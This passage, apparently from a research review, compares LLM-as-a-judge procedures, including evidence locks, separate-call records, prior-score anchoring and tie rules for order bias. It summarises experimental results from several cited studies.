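Singh's experiment enforces the lock with separate calls. In the first call of the evidence lock, the judge lists the evidence on both answers without naming a winner. The second call contains only this list, and the judge must choose A, B or a tie.

Singh compared this with three other methods. In standard judging, the judge explains its reasoning and gives a verdict in one call. Structured one-call judging adds a list of criteria and exact evidence to that call. The pointwise lock uses a third call to compare two separate assessments.

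The test used 1,500 pairs, 500 from each of three sources. HelpSteer3 provides pairs of chatbot replies. Singh paired the highest- and lowest-rated passages for each question in FeedbackQA. Singh also took one pair per prompt from CoVal, a set of ranked replies, choosing pairs on which a majority of people preferred the same reply. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, assessed every pair in both orders under all four procedures, which gives 24,000 judgments.

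| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5: agreement (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: order inconsistency (%) | GPT-5: agreement (%) | GPT-5: order inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3 | 10.9 | 75.8 | 8.3 |
| Structured, one call | 76.0 | 9.4 | 75.6 | 7.8 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 15.9 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3 | 18.6 | 69.2 | 12.7 |

The inconsistency figures for structured judging and the pointwise lock combine the standard rates with the differences Singh reports, so they may be off by about 0.1 because of rounding. The next table gives the main differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

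| Comparison | Judge | Change in agreement | Change in order inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured against standard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.7 (−0.3 to +1.7) | −1.5 (−3.3 to +0.3) |
| Structured against standard | GPT-5 | −0.2 (−1.1 to +0.7) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +1.1) |
| Evidence lock against structured | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −4.3 (−5.7 to −2.8) | +9.5 (+7.4 to +11.7) |
| Evidence lock against structured | GPT-5 | −5.6 (−7.0 to −4.2) | +8.0 (+5.8 to +10.2) |
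| Pointwise lock against standard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −8.0 (−9.8 to −6.3) | +7.7 (+5.4 to +10.0) |
| Pointwise lock against standard | GPT-5 | −6.5 (−8.2 to −4.8) | +4.4 (+2.5 to +6.4) |

Asking for criteria and evidence while the answers were still in view did not clearly change agreement or inconsistency for either judge. The intervals rule out a gain in agreement of more than 1.7 points and a fall in inconsistency of more than 3.3 points. The standard prompt already asked for an analysis and a decisive criterion, and both judges could reason at length before they replied, so the comparison measures the effect of asking for a more detailed record rather than the effect of writing any record.

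The evidence lock clearly made judging worse. It roughly doubled order inconsistency for both judges. Agreement was also lower than under standard judging on all three sources, by 2.4 to 4.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 to 7.2 points for GPT-5, so the drop was not due to one unusual dataset.

The pointwise lock's failure is more surprising. Separate calls prevent the order of the answers from affecting the assessments, but the final call still has to present the two assessments in some order. The assessments may also be hard to compare, because the judge wrote each one without knowing which details would distinguish that answer from the other.

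### What the lock changes at once

Unlike structured judging, the evidence lock adds a call, separates the notes from the decision, freezes the notes, and removes both answers and the original question from the final step. The judge must therefore choose between the answers without seeing what the user asked, except where the notes repeat it. Singh acknowledges that the experiment cannot show which of these changes caused the harm, but favours the explanation that the notes leave out something the verdict needs and the final call can't recover it.

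A secondary analysis fits that account. Another model compared Claude's explanations with the reasons people had given for their preferences. The explanations contained the decisive human criterion in 72.1% of cases under structured judging, 65.2% under the evidence lock and 62.1% under the pointwise lock. No person checked these labels.

Some of the extra inconsistency may be random variation rather than a response to order. Neither judge could run at temperature zero with reasoning on, so the same prompt could produce different notes each time. These differences have more chances to build up in a procedure with two or three calls. Singh did not repeat calls in the same order, so the experiment can't separate random variation from a true order effect. Reusing one set of notes for both orders, as Zarei and colleagues did, would remove part of the random variation.

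Ties may also affect the results more than the averages show. All four procedures allowed a tie, but the human labels in this experiment include no ties, so a tie always counts as wrong. A tie in one order and a winner in the other also counts as inconsistent. Singh does not report how often the judges chose a tie.

A few extra ties could bring both agreement and order inconsistency close to Claude's actual figures under the evidence lock. Under structured judging, Claude had 76.0% agreement and 9.4% order inconsistency. If a lock turned 5% of its verdicts into ties at random, agreement would fall to 76.0% × 0.95, or about 72%. A pair that was consistent would have a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of a tie in exactly one order, so inconsistency would rise to about 18%.

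This does not show that ties caused Claude's decline, and the same random-tie model fits GPT-5 less well. Random ties frequent enough to explain GPT-5's loss of agreement would raise its inconsistency to about 20%, above the 15.9% that Singh measured.

### Splitting the work without removing the source

The most useful missing comparison is with a judge that writes its notes in one call and decides in another, with the source still available. Xu (2026) tested a procedure like this on fact-checking in *Cherry-pick Override*. The judge reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. Judges often choose one side even when the evidence is mixed. In the two-stage version, the judge first lists the supporting and refuting evidence without giving a verdict. It then gives its verdict in a new call that contains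 the claim, the original evidence and the list.

On about 150 claims with mixed evidence, the evidence list reduced the share of one-sided verdicts from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b. The share did not clearly change for Mistral Small 4. With the list, GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly called the evidence conflicting on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%. For that judge, the list removed 17 wrongly one-sided verdicts and added 11 wrong verdicts of conflicting evidence. For gpt-oss-120b, it removed 14 wrongly one-sided verdicts and added no errors of the other kind.

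Splitting the task therefore doesn't have to make a judge worse, at least in fact-checking. Xu did not test pairwise preferences or answer order, so the result only weakly suggests that removing the source caused the harm in Singh's experiment. Xu's result also shows that a judge with an open record can still disregard evidence it has listed. In the two-stage version, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, and in 18 of those cases its own list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

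Learning Commons' *Sentence Structure* evaluator, a commercial-style grading tool, uses the same division of labour. It rates how complex the sentences in an informational text are for a given school grade, on a four-level scale. According to its documentation, users must run it in two stages because combining them reduces accuracy. This looks like practical support for writing a record first.

Learning Commons' evaluator uses a different procedure from a locked record. According to *About this evaluator*, the first stage uses a program and a language model to count features such as words per sentence and types of sentence, and then a fixed calculation normalises the counts. In the second stage, GPT-4o gives the rating. Earlier instructions from Learning Commons list the text itself, the grade level and the statistics as inputs to the second stage, so the judge can check the record against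 the source. The record also contains quantities that have a correct value, rather than opinions about quality.

According to the same instructions, the stages are separate because the evaluator can "get confused when the stages are combined". The documentation gives no accuracy figure for a combined version. Learning Commons reports 54% accuracy for the evaluator and 42% for a simple prompt with the same model and temperature. But the simple prompt also lacks the statistics and detailed thresholds, and the developers chose the final design after testing more than 150 combinations of prompts, models and temperatures, so the 12-point gain can't be attributed to the two stages alone. The evaluator also scores one text at a time, so it provides no evidence about the effects of answer order.

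A judge that can see the source may still not use it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited outdated internet standards. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and its replacement, and in some runs they also saw a line from a register of replacements. For 24 documents, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the register, so the line listed the old document as still in force.

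| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | With the incomplete register | With the register presented as an unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

The judges could have found most of these errors in the texts, but they relied on the register instead. Labelling the register an unverified note led every judge except Gemma to catch most of the errors that the register had made it miss. Those three judges also began to raise false alarms again about documents that were still valid, so they seem to have ignored the register more rather than weighed it better.

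The judge was given this register, whereas the judges in the other experiments wrote their own notes. A judge may trust its own notes more or less than a record it is given. Still, Shah and colleagues show that a record can come close to binding a judge when the prompt presents it as authoritative, even if the judge can also see the source.

### How both results could hold

The two direct tests measured different outcomes, so they contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Tapwal and colleagues changed the labels and measured how the verdicts shifted. They did not measure order inconsistency or agreement with human preferences on pairs with a clear winner. Singh swapped the order of the answers and measured both, but added no labels. A locked record could make a judge both less responsive to labels and less accurate.

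The two studies also differ in how often a tie is the correct verdict. If locked notes make a judge more cautious, it will give more ties. Ties are usually correct on Tapwal's pairs, where they also limit how much labels can affect the verdict, but they are always wrong on Singh's. The same change in a judge could therefore produce both the large improvement in Tapwal's study and the decline in Singh's.

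The difference in enforcement supports the same conclusion. Singh's final call omits the answers, so the judge cannot recover details missing from the notes. If Tapwal and colleagues used the prompt they printed, their judges could look back at the summaries whenever the notes were inadequate. Their procedure would then be closer to structured judging with an added scoring rule than to the evidence lock, and its success would not be evidence for removing the answers.

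The judges also differ, and a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters may need explicit steps that a large reasoning model performs by itself. There is only poor evidence that small models are also more easily swayed by irrelevant cues and so have more to gain from a lock. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight judges that an answer had received a low score on an earlier attempt, but the score was random.

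Their set of judges included three of Tapwal's and one of Singh's. On a scale from 0 to 5, the false history lowered the average score by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.07 for Gemma 2 9B. The change for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The strongest of these four judges changed its scores the most, at least for this kind of cue.

Strong judges may therefore still need protection from framing cues, and access to evidence alone does not provide it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the material overturned an average of 11% of initially correct verdicts, and a firm remark attributed to an expert overturned 31%. Singh's results do not show whether a locked record would reduce such effects, but they do show that it could make judging worse. With one, both judges lost 4 to 6 points of agreement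 and became about twice as likely to change their verdict after a swap.

On pairs with a clear winner, Singh's study deserves more weight because it has human labels, confidence intervals, both answer orders and a lock that the judge could not bypass. The evidence for Proof-Before-Preference comes from nearly equivalent summaries, much weaker judges and label effects that do not follow the labels. Neither study tested frozen notes on a mix of true ties and clear winners with the question and answers still visible at the final step. That test would show whether freezing the notes itself helps, apart from encouraging ties and hiding the source.

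## How errors in an early record reach the verdict

A final step that works only from notes inherits whatever is wrong with them. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy. Answer A is plain but safe. Answer B is livelier and easier to follow, but it uses almond flour. A should win, and a judge's notes can prevent that in four ways:

- They omit the decisive fact. The notes cover B's clear steps and leave out the almond flour.
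- They flatten a trade-off. The notes list one fault for each answer, "bland" for A and "unsuitable ingredient" for B, so a danger and a matter of taste look equal.
- They contain a false statement. The notes place the almond flour in A.
- They preserve a framing cue. A label credits B to a professional chef, and the notes describe B's method as expert. The final step never sees the label but still reads the praise.

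*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common omissions are relative to false statements. It studies systems in which a small model condenses long documents to help answer a question, and a larger model answers from the condensed text alone. Of the errors in condensing, 33.3% left no answer in the text and 30.4% left out details that the answer needed, so nearly two-thirds were omissions. The other 36.3% put a wrong answer in the text.

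The model that wrote the condensed text also affected accuracy more than the model that read it. On questions about clinical reports, moving from a Qwen 2.5 writer of about 1 billion parameters to one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Moving from a 70-billion-parameter reader to one of 405 billion raised it by no more than 12%. If judging works the same way, using a strong model for the verdict can't make up for a poor record.

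### Why a record can't add evidence but can still help

Write X for everything the judge reads, Y for the right verdict and R for the record. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the judge makes R from X alone, then

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X).

By the data processing inequality, a record R written only from material X can't contain more information about the right verdict than X does. A perfect reader of X therefore never gains by using R instead, and loses whenever R omits something relevant. The limit doesn't apply if the judge runs code or looks up a fact while writing the record, because this can add evidence that X did not contain.

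Real judges are not perfect readers, so a list of each answer's errors can help them use information that the answers already contain. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message that contains an opponent's plans in code. Decoding the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable. He and colleagues found a case of this with the clinical reports, where systems that worked from summaries by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o reading the reports directly.

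A record can also help by leaving out a misleading cue, such as an irrelevant label. If changing the label doesn't change the record R, a final step that sees only R can't respond to the label. Omitting the label loses no useful information, because it has no bearing on the right verdict.

This fails when the cue has already shaped the notes. In the cake example, the verdict still depends on the chef label, and the bias is harder to correct than before. A judge given the label might discount it, but the final step receives only the word "expert", with nothing to show that it came from the label.

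### When one lost fact cancels the gain

Suppose a judge that reads the answers directly is right 75% of the time. A second judge works from a record that keeps the decisive fact in 90% of cases. It is right 78% of the time when the fact is there, and 50% of the time when it is missing. Its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 78% + 0.10 × 50% = 75.2%.

Losing one fact in ten cancels nearly all of a three-point gain. If the direct judge has accuracy d and the record-based judge has accuracy a when the fact survives, the record-based judge is more accurate overall only when the record keeps the fact in more than (d − 0.5)/(a − 0.5) of cases. With d = 0.75 and a = 0.78, that threshold is about 89%.

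| Decisive fact kept | Accuracy from the record |
|---|---|
| 95% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 75.2% |
| 85% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% |

A false record lowers accuracy more than an uninformative one. If the notes in the remaining 10% of cases point to the wrong answer, and the judge is then right only 20% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 72.2%. An uninformative record can also reduce stability, because a judge with nothing to go on may choose by position. Its verdict would then flip on all of those pairs, 10% of the total, when the answers swap places.

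A record can help more when the direct judge has a large bias to remove. If removing a misleading label raised accuracy to 85% on the cases where the fact survives, overall accuracy would be 81.5%, and the record could lose the fact in more than a quarter of cases before it did worse than direct judging. But if the label had influenced the notes, so that accuracy on those cases stayed at 75%, overall accuracy would be 72.5%, lower than with direct judging.

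A record therefore helps most when the judge is easily misled and the notes are nearly complete. Singh's strong judges probably had little bias to remove on ordinary preference pairs, so the main effect of the evidence lock would have been the harm from omissions.

### Fluent reasoning that is wrong

False statements are especially hard to catch when they are part of a plausible argument. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this on language-model judges. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Ten judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

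| Judge | Passed, answer alone (%) | Passed, with reasoning (%) | Verdicts right, answer alone (%) | Verdicts right, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 79.0 | 54.0 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 75.8 | 84.0 |

The same reasoning misled the weaker judges but helped two of the strong ones, which found errors in it. Those two benefited only because the reasoning was visibly poor. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues suspect that even its wrong arguments looked sound.

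Errors near the start had more effect than errors near the end. In a follow-up test, Qwen3-8B as the judge passed 91.0% of answers with the original reasoning. After the researchers added four false and irrelevant statements, it passed 76.2% with the statements at the end and 47.6% with them at the beginning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 36.2% with the statements at the end and to 23.4% with them at the beginning.

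The judges here read another model's reasoning supporting an answer rather than their own notes, and they had to reply without reasoning themselves. Still, the results suggest that a judge reading notes from an earlier call will not reliably notice a false note, especially if a strong model wrote it.

### How an earlier score pulls the next one

A record can also carry a previous verdict. The August 2026 experiment in which Kapetanovic and colleagues showed eight judges a random earlier score gives the most detailed picture of the effect. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

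- **No metadata:** the judge sees the task, answer and rubric.
- **Revision notice only:** the prompt adds that the answer is a revision.
- **Revision notice with a prior score:** the prompt also gives an attempt number and an earlier score.

The prior score was always below 4, the threshold for acceptance, and the answer never changed. Each judge scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-metadata condition. Cohen's d is the change in the mean divided by the typical spread of the scores.

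| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
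| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the interval barely excludes zero. Larger judges were not clearly less affected. The average effect was smallest in code review, at −0.05 points, and ranged from −0.28 to −0.34 in the other three categories.

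Part of the effect may come from telling the judge that the answer had failed before, whatever its prior score. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave a mean score of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Changing that prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summarisation task, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, so the number itself sometimes matters. The prior-score prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout, and the experiment did not separate their effects from that of the score.

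A judge can reasonably give some weight to what looks like a genuine earlier evaluation. This is a problem for anyone designing a procedure, because the new score then no longer counts as a second opinion.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task. In the first, they instructed the judge to analyse each criterion step by step, with evidence, before scoring. In the second, they warned it to disregard prior scores and revision metadata.

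| Prompt | No metadata | With prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the gap. Step-by-step analysis widened it by raising the score without metadata while barely changing the score with metadata. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but any prior score still lowered the result. The test used only one answer and one judge, so it can't show how the remedies work in general.

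Another experiment used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 judged those 222 again, it corrected 21.6% with no metadata, 23.0% with the revision notice, and 11.3% with both the notice and the old label. Showing the old label therefore cut the correction rate by about half.

On the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of the 167 verdicts it had got right changed to the label supplied. The warning worked much better here, with accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6%.

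A judge's own part scores can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when a judge scored several qualities of a summary in one reply, earlier scores shifted later ones towards them. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence was scored later in the reply. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models combining several peer reviews gave too much weight to the first, even when later reviews contradicted it, especially when the models reasoned step by step.

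### When a model's first answer stays in view

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, it received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, then answered again. The researchers left the first answer in the conversation in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

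The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new evidence.

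Simple copying doesn't explain why the model tended to keep an answer it could see. In an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these replaced answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. The tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to a different model. In that case, the model changed 33.2% of answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

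The model also reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should become

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

The model should still choose b. But when its first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule requires. A shift of that size would leave its confidence in b at about 0.37, so it would switch to a.

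These were factual questions, but if judges behave similarly when evaluating answers, a provisional winner in the record will be hard to overturn when the judge continues in the same conversation. Passing the record to a new call as another model's work might weaken this effect, but would not necessarily remove the influence of a score. The prompts that Kapetanovic and colleagues used did not identify the prior score as the judge's own, and it still lowered most judges' scores.

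### Early assumptions in long conversations

In long conversations, a model may answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, so a model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

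Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. Models kept 95% of their performance when the same pieces came as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. Models filled gaps with assumptions, offered full solutions too early and kept relying on those solutions after new information had made them wrong.

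Repeating the source helped only partly. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One per turn, then all repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

In the last column, the final message contains everything the model needs. The remaining gap of 14 to 18 points comes from the earlier conversation, which is still in context. A judge with access to both the source and a faulty record could face the same problem, so restoring the source may not fully repair a locked procedure.

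Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) ran a similar test in September and found drops of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

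They then replayed finished conversations, replacing every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required software tools and fell by 13 on programming, where earlier drafts were presumably useful. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points.

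Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But replacing 57.6% of the replies made no difference, and 10.8% of the replies had been helping. The harmful replies were not consistently early or late, so dropping the oldest notes would not reliably remove them.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that reasoning errors and invented facts in a model's earlier replies spread to later turns. It also found that one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often preserved the quality of later ones with about an eighth of the context. Laban's team recommends having the model summarise the user's requests and starting a new conversation from that summary, so that the requirements carry over without the failed attempts. This is a further reason to keep scores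 and provisional winners out of a judge's record.

### Repairing a record

If the judge must quote the passage behind each note, a program can confirm that the passage exists. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, as part of a method called RULERS. A model turns a human rubric into a fixed checklist, which the judge applies to every text. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible. A formula converts the marks into scores, and a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then adjusts the scores to the human scale.

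On student essays, RULERS with GPT-4o reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods. On summaries judged by Llama 3.1 8B, RULERS reached 0.21 and the best alternative 0.26. RULERS had an advantage in these comparisons because its scores were adjusted to the human scale and the other methods' scores were not. Hong and colleagues also tested the other methods with this adjustment and RULERS with parts removed, and concluded that the fixed criteria and cited evidence also contributed to its results. They tested scores for single texts, not comparisons of two texts shown in both orders.

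A quotation check can catch a passage the judge invented, but not a real passage it misread or one it left out. If these kinds of error occur in the same proportions in judges' notes as in the condensed documents, the check would miss most of them.

A judge could log each revision to its notes, as forensic examiners do under linear sequential unmasking, keeping the original note, the correction and the passage that justifies it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but often succeed once they know where the error is. Checking one note at a time against the source should therefore work better than asking the judge whether it is sure, which may provoke the overreaction that Kumaran and colleagues observed.

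The checker should not see the earlier verdict, because GPT-4.1 made half as many corrections on the marketing messages when it saw the old label. This is the closest test on judges, but GPT-4.1 was giving fresh verdicts rather than editing a record, so the benefit of a correction log has so far only been inferred.

**Several independent records.** Suppose each record misses the decisive fact 10% of the time and contains a particular false statement 5% of the time. The results of drawing three records depend on how the system combines them:

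| What the final record keeps | Decisive fact missing | False statement present |
|---|---|---|
| One record only | 10% | 5% |
| Everything in any of three records | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Only what at least two of three contain | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Pooling everything nearly eliminates omissions but collects false statements. Keeping only what two records share reduces both.

These figures assume that the records fail independently, which is optimistic when one model reads the same answers three times. If half the omissions are facts that the judge always misses, pooling three records still leaves the fact out about 5% of the time. By the earlier calculation, accuracy would then be 76.6% instead of almost 78%. Kapetanovic and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies they did not test, so their experiment does not show whether extra records reduce the influence of a prior score.

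Adding more records also doesn't protect against a label that appears in every prompt, because the label can bias all of them in the same direction. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows.

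## Simpler ways to stabilise a verdict, and what each costs

Leaving a misleading label out of the prompt costs nothing. A written record adds tokens to every judgment, and for the same money a designer could run an ordinary judge several times. Singh measured the average number of tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to judge a pair in one order. The last column doubles that figure to cover both orders.

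| Procedure | Calls, one order | Tokens, one order | Tokens, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1,279 | 2,558 |
| Structured, one call | 1 | 1,864 | 3,728 |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 4,183 | 8,366 |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 6,825 | 13,650 |

Standard judging in both orders uses 39% fewer tokens than one evidence lock in a single order. Three standard judgments (3,837 tokens) also use fewer tokens than one evidence lock. These counts exclude input text, and the judge has to reread the question and both answers for a second standard call. The median pair of answers in HelpSteer3 has 3,128 characters, or roughly 800 tokens, so including the rereading makes the difference smaller but usually doesn't eliminate it. Reusing one set of notes for both orders would also reduce the locks' token use below the figures in the last column.

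### Calling a disagreement a tie

The usual way to use a second call is to judge the pair again with the answers swapped, as in the test for order inconsistency. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie. Apart from random variation, the order of the answers can no longer affect the result.

The tie rule doesn't improve the judge's individual verdicts, though. It turns every flip into a tie, which is wrong wherever people picked a winner, so agreement with people falls to the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. For Judge X from the first section, agreement drops from 70% to 60%, while order inconsistency drops from 20% to zero. The winners it still names are more reliable, with 60 of 80 (75%) correct.

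In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the rule on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, where people could also call a tie, and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. The table gives percentage agreement with human labels. In the "swap and record" columns, the judge also reasoned step by step and scored five criteria in each call.

| Judge | MT-Bench: one call | Swap | Swap and record | LLMBar: one call | Swap | Swap and record |
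|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

Swapping slightly raised every judge's agreement on MT-Bench but lowered it on LLMBar, where the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

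A record can reduce this waste by making the two verdicts differ less often. With the record, Claude's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. But on LLMBar, Claude did best with step-by-step reasoning in a single call (87.0%), and Llama scored 13 points lower with the combined procedure than with one ordinary call.

### What a tie can conceal

A tie from this rule may reflect only a preference for one position, rather than a judgment that the two answers are equally good. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), judges voted four times on each pair, twice in each order. Of 929 two-against-two ties from Qwen3.6-27B at temperature zero, 905 occurred because the model chose the answer shown first in all four calls.

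When the judge is strongly biased, the rule leaves few pairs with a winner. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 sampled pairs, so the rule would leave fewer than a quarter of them with a winner.

Feng and colleagues use a simple model to show how position bias can lower accuracy under a tie rule. Both judges below vote four times and choose the better answer 60% of the time on average.

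| | No position bias | Strong position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct vote, in each order | 60% and 60% | 100% and 20% |
| Correct majority | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Tie | 34.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong majority | 17.9% | 0% |
| Correct if a coin settles ties | 64.8% | 68.0% |

The biased judge is less accurate if ties count as failures and more accurate if a coin settles them.

The rule for handling ties also mattered in practice. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, repeated calls became more consistent, but two-against-two ties rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Estimated accuracy fell by 1.9 points when ties counted as failures and rose by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the gap between them was. When ties were left undecided, wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points and abstentions rose by 14.7. On these estimates,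 the lower temperature is better only if an abstention is less than about 87% as bad as an error.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* points out that even a well-calibrated judge often flips on close pairs, so some ties are still the right result. The tie rule treats these pairs the same as pairs where position outweighed a real difference.

### Averaging over both orders

If the judge returns a score or a probability, a program can average the two results. Write p₁ for the probability that A is better when A comes first, and p₂ for the same probability when B comes first. The combined probability is

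(p₁ + p₂)/2.

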